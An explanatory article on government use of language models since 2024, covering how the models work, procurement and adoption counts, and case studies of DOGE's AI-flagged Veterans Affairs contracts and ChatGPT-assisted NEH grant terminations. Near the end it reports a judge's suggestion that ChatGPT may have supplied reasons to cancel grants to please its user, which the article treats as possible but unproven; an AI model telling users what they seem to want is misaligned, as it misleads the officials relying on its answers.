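# Government use of large language models for administration and regulation since 2024

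## How language models entered government offices

A large language model, or language model for short, is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text in response to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on such models. Individual officials began trying them soon after ChatGPT became public in late 2022. Since 2024, national and local governments have used them as a matter of policy, and some have cut staff at the same time.

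Governments have repeatedly used language models for four tasks. They have used them to draft new rules and pick out old ones for repeal. They have reviewed spending by using a model to assess each contract or grant. They have used models to summarise or sort the files of individual people, such as asylum seekers or the unemployed. And they have given staff AI assistants for general office work (emails, briefings, translations, meeting notes, computer code), which is probably the most common use. Errors do much more harm in some of these tasks than in others. A wrong line in a case summary can lead an official to refuse someone's application, which is far more serious than the few minutes wasted by a clumsy email.

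### From prompt to answer

An official starts with a prompt, which contains the instructions and material for a task. For example, she might paste in a 40-page contract and ask whether her agency still needs the service. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how probable each possible next token is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (South Dakota Legislative Research Council, 2026), a briefing for state legislators, quotes a definition from 2000 that still describes the core task, which is "to estimate the probability of a word given its history". The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions over an enormous body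 of text. Many recent models also write out lengthy intermediate steps before the answer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, reports that this helps with complex tasks such as legal interpretation but uses more computing power.

Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. The first version of ChatGPT could handle a few thousand words. Leading models now handle hundreds of pages, but developers who build a tool around a model may set a much lower limit to save time or money. Text beyond the limit never reaches the model, and neither does anything an official knows but leaves out of the prompt. The answer can look just as complete without this information. A contract rarely states how many people depend on the service, so a model given only the contract has no good basis for estimating that number.

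A hallucination is model output that presents something false or invented as fact, such as a non-existent source. Hallucinations occur because the model picks likely words without checking whether the finished sentence is true. Court citations and journal references have very regular forms, so a model can easily generate a convincing fake. The South Dakota briefing cites Stanford tests from 2024 in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58 to 82% of legal queries, and two commercial legal research tools on more than 17% and more than 34%. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to tools in 2026.

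The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This gives the model real text to work from and lets the reader check the answer against it. Lu and colleagues report that SkillsFuture Singapore, a government training agency, uses such a system to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the search can return the wrong passage or the model can misstate what a passage says.

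### Earlier systems of a different kind

The best-known scandals over automated welfare did not involve language models. Australia's Robodebt scheme, in the second half of the 2010s, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and treated any mismatch with the person's own reports as a sign of debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they rightly claimed benefits. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a statistical model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores more closely. The scoring was part of a wider scandal in which the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

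These systems differ in how easy it is to find their errors. A fixed formula makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position, so understanding one case can lead auditors to thousands more. A scoring model is harder to explain, but it produces numbers that auditors can compare across groups. A language model produces prose, its errors differ from file to file, and the same prompt can give a different answer on a second run, so finding one mistake helps much less in finding the next.

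Public lists of government AI mix these kinds of system. One early use at the US Small Business Administration, for example, was a 2021 machine-learning tool for spotting fraud in pandemic loans, which was not a chatbot.

### Human review and what it needs

The standard safeguard is for an official to review model output before it takes effect. South Dakota's policy requires executive-branch staff to treat generated text as a starting point and check its accuracy before relying on it. Utah requires anyone who writes a police report with a language model to certify that they have read and reviewed it. These rules establish who is responsible for the text, but they cannot guarantee that reviewers will catch errors.

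One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of 12 federal agencies by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, reports a similar concern from officials at the Defense Department and NASA, who said that some users do not understand how a system produces its results and can feel falsely certain about them. Fluent prose probably makes this worse, since readers often take awkward writing as a sign of careless work and language models seldom write awkwardly. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell what is missing from it.

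Checking capacity is the staff time, expertise, records and authority an institution has for finding and correcting errors in model output. If a model summarises 600 files a day and properly comparing each summary with the original takes ten minutes, checking them all takes 100 hours, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. An office that checks one file in twenty needs only five hours, but it leaves any errors in the other nineteen uncorrected.

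Government offices need staff who know the subject at least as much as they need staff who know AI. In Minnesota, linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations and then review the drafts, and work that once took weeks can take under 48 hours, according to *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, published by OpenAI, which sells the tool. The arrangement is sensible because the linguists could have done the translation without the model, so they can recognise a bad one. Offices also need technical staff to test a tool before anyone relies on it, but the US government has been hiring them slowly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 318 federal technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, and only 160 full-time listings that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the study's publication in April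 2026.

The records and authority needed for oversight are easier to overlook. A reviewer needs the original file, and a later auditor also needs the prompt and the output. Neither can do much without the power to stop or reverse a decision.

AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out several steps by themselves, such as searching, editing files and sending results, make checking more demanding. An error in an early step can carry through to later ones, and officials may have no draft to review along the way unless the agent is set up to pause for approval. MeriTalk (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google launched a preview of an agent platform for US agencies that can compare vendors' proposals with contract requirements, analyse regulations and process citizens' pay stubs and leases. Google says the answers link to the page and paragraph of the source document, which would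 shorten checking considerably if the links are accurate. No independent test accompanied these claims.

### From restrictions to near-free licences

Federal agencies first responded to public chatbots by limiting their use, in large part because text that an employee types into a consumer product leaves the government's systems. The Department of Homeland Security set conditions for staff use in October 2023. By July 2025, GAO had found some restrictions at all 12 agencies it studied. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, allowed commercial tools only with publicly available information. The Department of Veterans Affairs barred staff from putting its sensitive data into public web-based tools.

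During 2024, agencies shifted their emphasis to approved tools. The Departments of Homeland Security and State introduced internal chatbots, DHSChat and StateChat, and the Defense Department issued rules for buying and using generative AI, which includes systems that produce images, audio or video as well as text. After the change of administration in January 2025, the government went from permitting the use of these tools to encouraging it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, but according to Brookings, his Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for agencies, kept many of the existing structures. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit access to leading language models, as far as practicable.

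Price stopped being an obstacle at about the same time. GSA had launched a central purchasing programme, OneGov, in April 2025. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* describes enthusiasm for its near-zero prices and doubts about how long they would last. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency for a year. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, which made them available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. That figure is a weak measure of how many people use the tools. The same official said that prices would "eventually increase".

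OpenAI's $1 deal with the General Services Administration (GSA) ended on 30 September 2026. Its replacement charges by the token at half price until the end of 2028 (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's offer ran to the end of October after an extension, and was followed by a 40% discount on tokens with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's $0.47 deal expired on 15 November, and the company has again extended its agreement with GSA (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

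Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects the end of introductory pricing to slow federal AI use over the following eight to ten months, ExecutiveGov reports. That seems plausible for heavy users, but less so for an employee who asks for help with a few emails a day. Paying by the token can also affect quality, because it costs an office more to submit a whole contract than just its first pages, and more again to run the model a second time to check its first answer.

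States have made similar arrangements. South Dakota holds government licences for Copilot and Gemini, and California has a statewide agreement that lets state and local agencies buy ChatGPT on the same half-price terms as federal agencies.

### What the adoption counts include

Every US federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish a yearly inventory of its AI use cases. The combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Brookings puts that at 69% above 2024 and five times the total for 2023, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 2024. The percentages differ only because the sources use different totals for 2024. GovExec uses 1,757, while Smith's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) uses 2,133. The higher total seems more accurate, because Brookings counts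 351 riskier uses in 2024 and gives them as 16.5% of all uses, which implies a total of about 2,130. The lower total probably comes from an earlier edition of the inventory.

Even 69% overstates the change in practice. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* to a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51%. A listed use may also be only a plan. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 of the 3,611 uses as deployed or piloted, and roughly 9% of the entries are for systems that agencies have already retired.

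These totals cover all types of AI. For generative AI, GAO reviewed the inventories of 11 agencies and found 32 uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, before the cheap licences arrived. It asked the agencies to confirm its classification, which makes this count more careful than most, although Veterans Affairs did not reply in time. Of the 282 uses, 159 had not gone beyond a stated need, a purchase or development, and the count includes some image tools, so the number of language models in daily use at those agencies in 2024 was well below 282.

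Much ordinary use does not show up in the federal AI inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets an agency report common commercial uses once, collectively, unless a use is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Common uses include drafting documents, summarizing long reports and writing computer code. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a small commission that hears workplace safety disputes, has a single row for improving written communications, which gives the product's name and a size band of 1–100. A department with 50,000 chatbot users could also report that use in a single row.

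Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. The figure is hard to take literally because several of those agencies, including the National Science Foundation, employ far fewer than 10,000 people. Still, it suggests that the use of chatbots for general office help had spread much further than the 3,611 entries indicate.

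Other uses never appear on the lists. A second GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the Defense Department had 378 AI uses as of February. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, though the law had required one since 2022.

Information about government use is less complete outside the United States. Britain and Japan have published usage figures for their civil-service assistants, but Lu and colleagues note that governments often keep purchase details confidential and that more deals probably exist than the public record shows. Their examples, which include a 12-month contract between Australia and OpenAI and a French and German partnership with the model developer Mistral, are illustrations rather than an international count.

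The US inventories also omit some of the most consequential uses, those deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE was a cost-cutting initiative, rather than a formal department, that President Trump created by executive order in January 2025. The order turned an existing White House technology unit into the US DOGE Service and placed small DOGE teams inside agencies to modernise government software. Those teams also helped cancel contracts and grants and cut staff. Elon Musk was the initiative's public face in its first months. GAO later reviewed DOGE staff's access to government systems at six agencies. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the auditors could not determine the full extent of that access or whether DOGE staff had followed security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority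 to investigate.

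## Contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the DOGE team at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), wrote a script that used a language model to read the department's contracts and label each one as "munchable" (his word for cancellable) or not. The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it contracts out a lot of work, from nursing-home care to boiler maintenance. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and a list of flagged contracts. It reported on them in June 2025, with comments from half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement. It also published long portions of the prompt, which Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints.

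### Thirty days for 90,000 contracts

In late February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14222, which gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants with their DOGE teams and to end or change them where appropriate. VA had roughly 90,000 contracts worth more than $67 billion, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). Reviewing all of them in 30 days meant reviewing about 3,000 a day.

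Lavingia started on 17 March, when more than half of the 30 days had gone. In *DOGE Days*, a blog post about his time there, he describes the existing method as a manual one in which staff found the PDF, contacted whoever was responsible and worked out whether VA needed the service. He finished a first version of his script on his second day with coding help from AI, and spent the rest of the week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them. He had nearly 15 years' experience in software but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. He told ProPublica that nobody could review that many contracts by hand in the time available, and that even with code "it's not really possible".

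### Two passes over the opening pages

The script sent each contract to the model twice. On the first pass, the model had to extract ten details, such as the vendor, a description of the service and the total value, and write "Not found" for any it could not find. On the second pass, it applied a list of criteria to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Both passes began with the same general instructions, which listed kinds of work to mark for cancellation. That list was irrelevant to the first pass, and specialists told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

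The model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document on both passes. A code comment attributes this to token limits. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because VA already had a contract for it, while the specialists noted that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. ProPublica equates 10,000 characters with about 2,500 words, though the true figure is probably lower, since English averages about six characters a word including spaces. This amounts to a few pages, which in a federal contract contain little more than summary information. Lavingia could have sent each contract in several parts, but the run would have been slower and more expensive.

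The cut-off also worked against the administration's own aims. The prompt marked anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion as "munchable", but the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement specialists said the first few pages of a contract were very unlikely to mention these topics.

### How the errors arose

The most conspicuous mistake came in the first pass, when the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those contracts would have totaled about $37 billion, more than half the value of everything VA had under contract, so adding up the column would have exposed the problem. ProPublica traced errors in contract values to the script giving the model an outdated version of a contract or the model picking the wrong number from a page. Lavingia did not need a language model for this step, because the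 values are already in USAspending, a public database. Looking up a contract number there takes little effort and gives the same answer every time.

The second pass sorted contracts by their distance from patient care. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was necessary consultants whose work VA could not bring in-house. The model was told to spare both. It was to mark as munchable everything at "Level 2+", described in the prompt as "multiple layers removed from veterans care", and any service that salaried employees could easily take over. These last two criteria mattered most. Nearly every justification the model wrote included some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

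Lavingia gave examples of direct care, including physical examinations, medication and the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but did not explain which equipment counted as critical or what a hospital needs to keep running. So the model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, on the grounds that a data connection is infrastructure, several layers away from clinical care, and that VA staff could probably provide it. That is a fair reading of the criteria, but a service's distance from clinical care is a poor measure of how much harm follows when it stops.

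In about a third of cases, the model's output included as a reason that the work could be done in-house, and it flagged more than 500 contracts under a list of "easily insourced" services such as call centres, basic IT support and recruitment. Whether VA can take on a call centre depends on its staffing, which the contract does not cover. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that such services are often cheaper to contract out, and that bringing them in-house could draw people away from patient care. Lavingia accepted that some of the work might be better left to contractors, and pointed out that VA could not hire replacements anyway because of a hiring freeze. The administration was also aiming to cut around 80,000 VA jobs.

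For one contract, the model wrote "not found" in every field but still flagged it for cancellation, with the explanation that there was no evidence of essential medical procedures and the services could be assumed to be administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text calls them "critical safety devices", so Lavingia's rule on critical medical equipment should have protected it. Presumably the relevant text came after the cut-off, or the script failed to read the file properly. The more basic fault is that the tool could recommend cancelling a contract when its record was blank. The published portions of the prompt allowed the model to answer "N/A" for a contract modification but gave it no way to set a contract aside for lack of information. A line or two of ordinary code could have sent any record with ten blanks to a person.

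The model also sometimes failed to follow clear instructions. The prompt exempts 17 kinds of audit, inspection and review, including checks on medical billing. The model still labelled many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services" and flagged them, in one case while describing the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing. These mistakes probably occurred because other parts of the long prompt listed administrative work as munchable. A current model could read whole contracts and would probably follow the exemptions better, but it would have no more information about whether VA had staff free to run a call centre.

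Lavingia revised the prompt after early runs, adding a section headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors". Each clarification told the model to flag something it had not flagged before, such as backup administrative roles. ProPublica found none that addressed a wrongly flagged contract. Revising a tool this way makes it flag more each time, whether or not the additional flags are correct. Lavingia guessed that he made the changes because a DOGE colleague had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

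ProPublica chose its examples from a much longer list and gives no overall error rate, so the examples show how the tool could fail but not how often it did. Some of the flags may well have been reasonable.

### Contracts flagged and contracts cancelled

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and VA officials told ProPublica that they had cancelled nearly 600. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, said the tool had resulted in the "wholesale slashing" of contracts, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025).

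The dates do not support this for most of the cancellations then known. VA announced 585 of them on 3 March 2025, two weeks before Lavingia arrived. Military Times' *After review, VA scales back plans for contract cancellations* (2025) reports that VA had planned to cancel about 875 contracts, halted the plan a day after announcing it because of public concern, and removed about 300 from the list after another week of review. The "nearly 600" were most likely these 585.

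The only direct evidence of the tool's effect is ProPublica's comparison of flagged contracts with cancelled ones. It found at least two dozen contracts that the tool flagged and VA had cancelled by June 2025, roughly 1% of the flags. They included maintenance of a gene sequencer used in cancer research, blood sample analysis for a VA research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. VA would not release its decisions, so the real overlap could be much larger. The number of cancellations the tool caused is unknown, because officials could have cancelled the same contracts for their own reasons or before the script ran.

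Later counts cover all cancellations, regardless of how VA selected them, so they do not settle the question. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Democratic members of the Senate committee had identified 655 cancelled contracts. A September 2026 review by VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found 435 terminations and another 100 that VA had reversed, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026).

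| Number | Date or period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 875 | February 2025 | Contracts VA first planned to cancel | Military Times |
| 585 | 3 March 2025 | Contracts VA said it was cancelling | Department of Veterans Affairs |
| Over 2,000 | From mid-March 2025 | Contracts the tool labelled munchable | ProPublica |
| 655 | Reported June 2025 | Senate Democrats' count of cancelled contracts | ProPublica |
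| 435, plus 100 reversed | Published September 2026 | Terminated contract actions, from 2,210 reviewed | Military Times |

The last two rows use different units. A contract action can be a single order within a larger contract (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*), so some of the 435 terminations ended only part of a contract.

The two sides also disagree about what VA cut. Blumenthal and Senator Angus King, an independent, wrote to the inspector general on 13 June 2025 that most of the roughly 650 contracts their staff had examined appeared to be for direct services to veterans or for critical operations, including more than 150 related to quality of care, medical oversight and hospital accreditation (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). The inspector general later classed 375 of the 435 terminated actions, or 86%, as consulting. Both descriptions could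 be largely right, because a hospital can hire consultants to prepare for accreditation or check its quality of care.

VA has consistently said that the cancellations did not harm care or benefits. Benjamin Ambrose's job under one cancelled contract had been to fix errors between VA systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. At a Senate forum in June 2025, he said that nobody was left at VA to do that work.

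### The human review

Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list of contracts with the munchable ones at the top. He said that VA ended no contract "without human review" and that its staff corrected the errors in contract values. Pete Kasperowicz, then VA's press secretary, also described multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. This would be a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, because a wrong flag would only take up a reviewer's time. Lavingia said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

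The plan depends on reviewers having enough time and a real chance to object. There is strong evidence that they lacked both, but it predates the tool. On 21 February 2025, VA leaders gave officials less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. Four days later, DOGE representatives and senior advisers ordered the terminations, although some reviews were incomplete. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or about 40 words. The email was sent a few weeks before Lavingia's analysis, so it shows what VA had been accepting as a review but not how staff reviewed his list.

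The February episode also shows that human review could catch mistakes when officials had enough time. The number of contracts proposed for termination fell as they continued their reviews. People also made bad decisions without using a model. On 25 February, VA terminated a contract for auditing the invoices of firms that carry out disability examinations, then reinstated it about six months later.

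Much less is known about the review of the tool's own list. Neither VA nor Lavingia has given ProPublica a count of the flags that staff rejected. Many employees said they could not tell who made the final decisions. VA said in a March press release that career experts could stop any cancellation they thought harmful, but sources inside the department told Military Times that officials had consulted key staff little or not at all.

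VA also may not have corrected contract values reliably. On 16 May 2025 it sent Congress a list of 446 terminated contract actions with a combined value of $120.9 billion. The inspector general found that VA had never terminated 78 of them. The list valued 16 at $1 billion or more, when none exceeded $150 million, and put one contract worth about $74 million at more than $21 billion. One official blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values, and another blamed employees who did not know contracting terms. Military Times reports no connection between these figures and Lavingia's script, but they are the kind of error he said VA staff were fixing.

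### What the auditors found

Blumenthal and King had asked the inspector general to examine the AI tool specifically, including who approved the code, how VA protected personal data, and which of the contracts Lavingia identified had ended. Military Times' account of the review contains no finding on these questions. It reports that VA had procedures for reviewing contracts before termination, that contracting officials generally followed federal purchasing rules, and that the inspector general made no recommendations. The government may end a contract for convenience whenever it judges this to be in its interest, so an official can follow the rules and still cancel something a hospital needs.

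VA says it saved more than $1 billion. The inspector general did not calculate savings but valued the terminated actions at $1.1 billion over their full terms, including money VA had already paid. VA also agreed to pay about $10.6 million to settle 117 of the terminations.

GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the government-wide savings DOGE claimed from contracts, grants and leases were wrong or lacked evidence. Its contract sample came from the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the US Agency for International Development, so it provides no evidence about the VA tool.

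Lavingia published a version of his code in late March 2025, with Elon Musk's approval, and some VA contractors wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. They could learn from the code what the model checked for, but not whether it had flagged their contracts or what officials did next. Reporters got the results only because a source gave them internal files, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May, after he gave a magazine interview about his work. VA called its use of AI on contracts a "commonsense precedent" and declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

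## Grant terminations at the US National Endowment for the Humanities

In March 2025, two DOGE employees used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museum projects and documentaries in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April, DOGE sent termination letters for more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no power to make them (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). The plaintiffs had obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so there is far more evidence about the model's role here than in the Veterans Affairs case.

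### The usual route to a grant

Congress created NEH in 1965. Normally, peer reviewers assess each proposal and NEH staff make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens with expertise in the field, then advises the agency's Chair, who decides. The law requires the Chair to wait for the Council's advice, with narrow exceptions such as small grants. Adam Wolfson, NEH's assistant chair for programs, testified that Chairs accept that advice more than 90% of the time because they trust peer review.

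NEH had rarely terminated grants. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, and the ones he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their awards. He knew of none made because a new administration disliked the topic. Grantees could therefore make plans that relied on the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, says NEH required her to take leave from teaching as a condition of her $60,000 fellowship. She lost the rest of the award about three months into her year of funding.

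### Staff ratings and keyword lists

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its connection to these subjects. This first review did not end any grants.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, from DOGE's Small Agencies Team, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the grants he disliked into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". A keyword search is much simpler than a language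 model and finds every description that contains a word, even if the word appears only in passing.

The same day, Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants. About $322 million of the grant money had not been paid out, and Cavanaugh wrote that it could "presumably be clawed back". Wolfson gave DOGE the staff ratings a day later. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published the exhibits and says Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, so a "low" rating was apparently treated the same as a "high" one.

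### One question about 1,162 grants

Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "N/A". His spreadsheet contains the model's answers for 1,162 grant descriptions. The prompt opened with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It asked for a factual answer in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. The version ACLS gives also told the model to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

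Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term, which people use for anything from hiring policies to a general commitment to fairness. The prompt was also broader than Trump's order, which required agencies to identify grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities. A history of a minority group does not obviously provide or advance DEI, but it does "relate" to diversity in some sense, and because the prompt included the words "at all", a faint connection was enough. When a whaling museum described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", ChatGPT answered that this was in line with DEI principles.

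Fox gave the model only the short description from NEH's spreadsheet, not the application or the peer reviewers' assessments. He and Cavanaugh had not read the applications either. Adding the applications would probably have helped only a little, because the prompt did not cover a project's purpose, methods or scholarly value. The prompt also did not let the model answer that it was unsure, and it limited answers to 120 characters, or about 20 words.

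ChatGPT did not reliably follow these simple instructions. Its answer about a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes runs to nearly 180 characters and includes the phrase "This description". Fox may have used more than one version of the prompt, which would explain the phrase. The excess length is a common failure, since language models process text in tokens and often misjudge character limits.

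NEH staff, who knew the programme, had already judged these grants to be unrelated to DEI, so Fox could have tested his prompt against their judgments. Each "Yes" contradicted the staff's assessment, and in an ordinary trial of a new tool, many such contradictions would be a reason to rewrite the prompt. But Fox testified that he wanted to find additional grants to terminate, and the contradictions were useful for that purpose.

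### A Dutch house and two veterans' projects

The Historic Albany Foundation had a grant to restore the Van Ostrande-Radliff House, the oldest building in Albany, New York, which dates from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT classed the project as DEI because it involved "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of that period, and the government terminated the grant. McMahon pointed out that Dutch settlers in colonial Albany were not a historically marginalised group.

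The project at the house would have preserved historic architecture, but it was a mistake to classify this as DEI. The answer was not a hallucination, and a reviewer who only compared it with the description would have found no invented fact. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needed a clear idea of what DEI meant and the freedom to reject the answer.

ChatGPT gave different answers for two projects about veterans. The WWII Chinese American GI Project had a grant for discussions of Chinese American veterans' service from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered yes, because the project would "uplift and recognize the contributions and experiences of Chinese American veterans", and the government terminated the grant. A project in West Texas planned for veterans, serving troops and local residents to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT answered no, because that project "focuses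 on veterans". McMahon writes that the veterans' ethnicity was the difference between the Chinese American project, which was marked for termination, and the West Texas one, which was not.

McMahon found that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's stated reason for flagging a project was based solely on the project's connection with a particular race, gender or other protected characteristic. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, giving as its reason that the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

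McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible if Fox entered many descriptions in one conversation, but the opinion does not establish that he did. The model also sometimes answered no. The loose wording of the question is enough to explain most of the examples.

### From spreadsheet to termination letter

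Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", next to a column marking each grant "Yes" or "No". He combined these with the staff ratings to make the lists he sent to McDonald. Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could be on the list of grants to keep.

A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon counts 1,057 grants terminated solely because the government had identified them as related to DEI. The remaining 400 or so are consistent with Wolfson's testimony that DOGE also wanted to end grants that did not match the new administration's priorities. The 1,057 appears to include grants that staff had flagged, so the number that depended on ChatGPT's answer is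 probably smaller.

McDonald saw the lists and the rationales, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. On 31 March, Fox asked him for a plan by the next morning and wrote that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

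On 1 April McDonald replied that where a rationale showed that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it. He added that "it's your decision" either way. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers showed McDonald individual rationales at his deposition in January 2026, he disagreed with several. One was for a University of Minnesota project to digitise old flap books, which have parts that readers can lift. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said that this "mischaracterizes the grant".

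McDonald did not oppose the cuts as a whole. He testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with as clean a slate as possible, and that he had been the final decision-maker. According to ACLS, he and Wolfson compiled the list of grants to keep as a recommendation, so they may have had some influence over which grants survived. They had much less influence over the other grants, and McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some projects and cancelled similar ones.

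DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom of the termination letters and sent them from addresses outside NEH. The letters told grantees that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda and that their grants failed to comply with the agreed terms. They did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE had not checked whether any individual grantee had complied.

ChatGPT's role became known only through a lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025, Judge McMahon found this record inadequate and ordered the government to supply the missing material. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence in the case of how DOGE had picked the grants to terminate.

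### The court's three grounds

McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Her first ground was that DOGE lacked authority, because Congress gave control of NEH's grants to its Chair and the President's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. Government lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was "purely advisory". McDonald's email of 1 April was strong evidence that DOGE had made the decisions at NEH.

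She also found that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may spend public money on its own message, but it may not favour some viewpoints over others when it funds private people to express their views. McMahon held that NEH grants pay for private speech, since grantees own their work and must state that their views are not necessarily the agency's. She called cancelling grants because they seemed to express support for DEI "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She found that the government had also penalised grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration.

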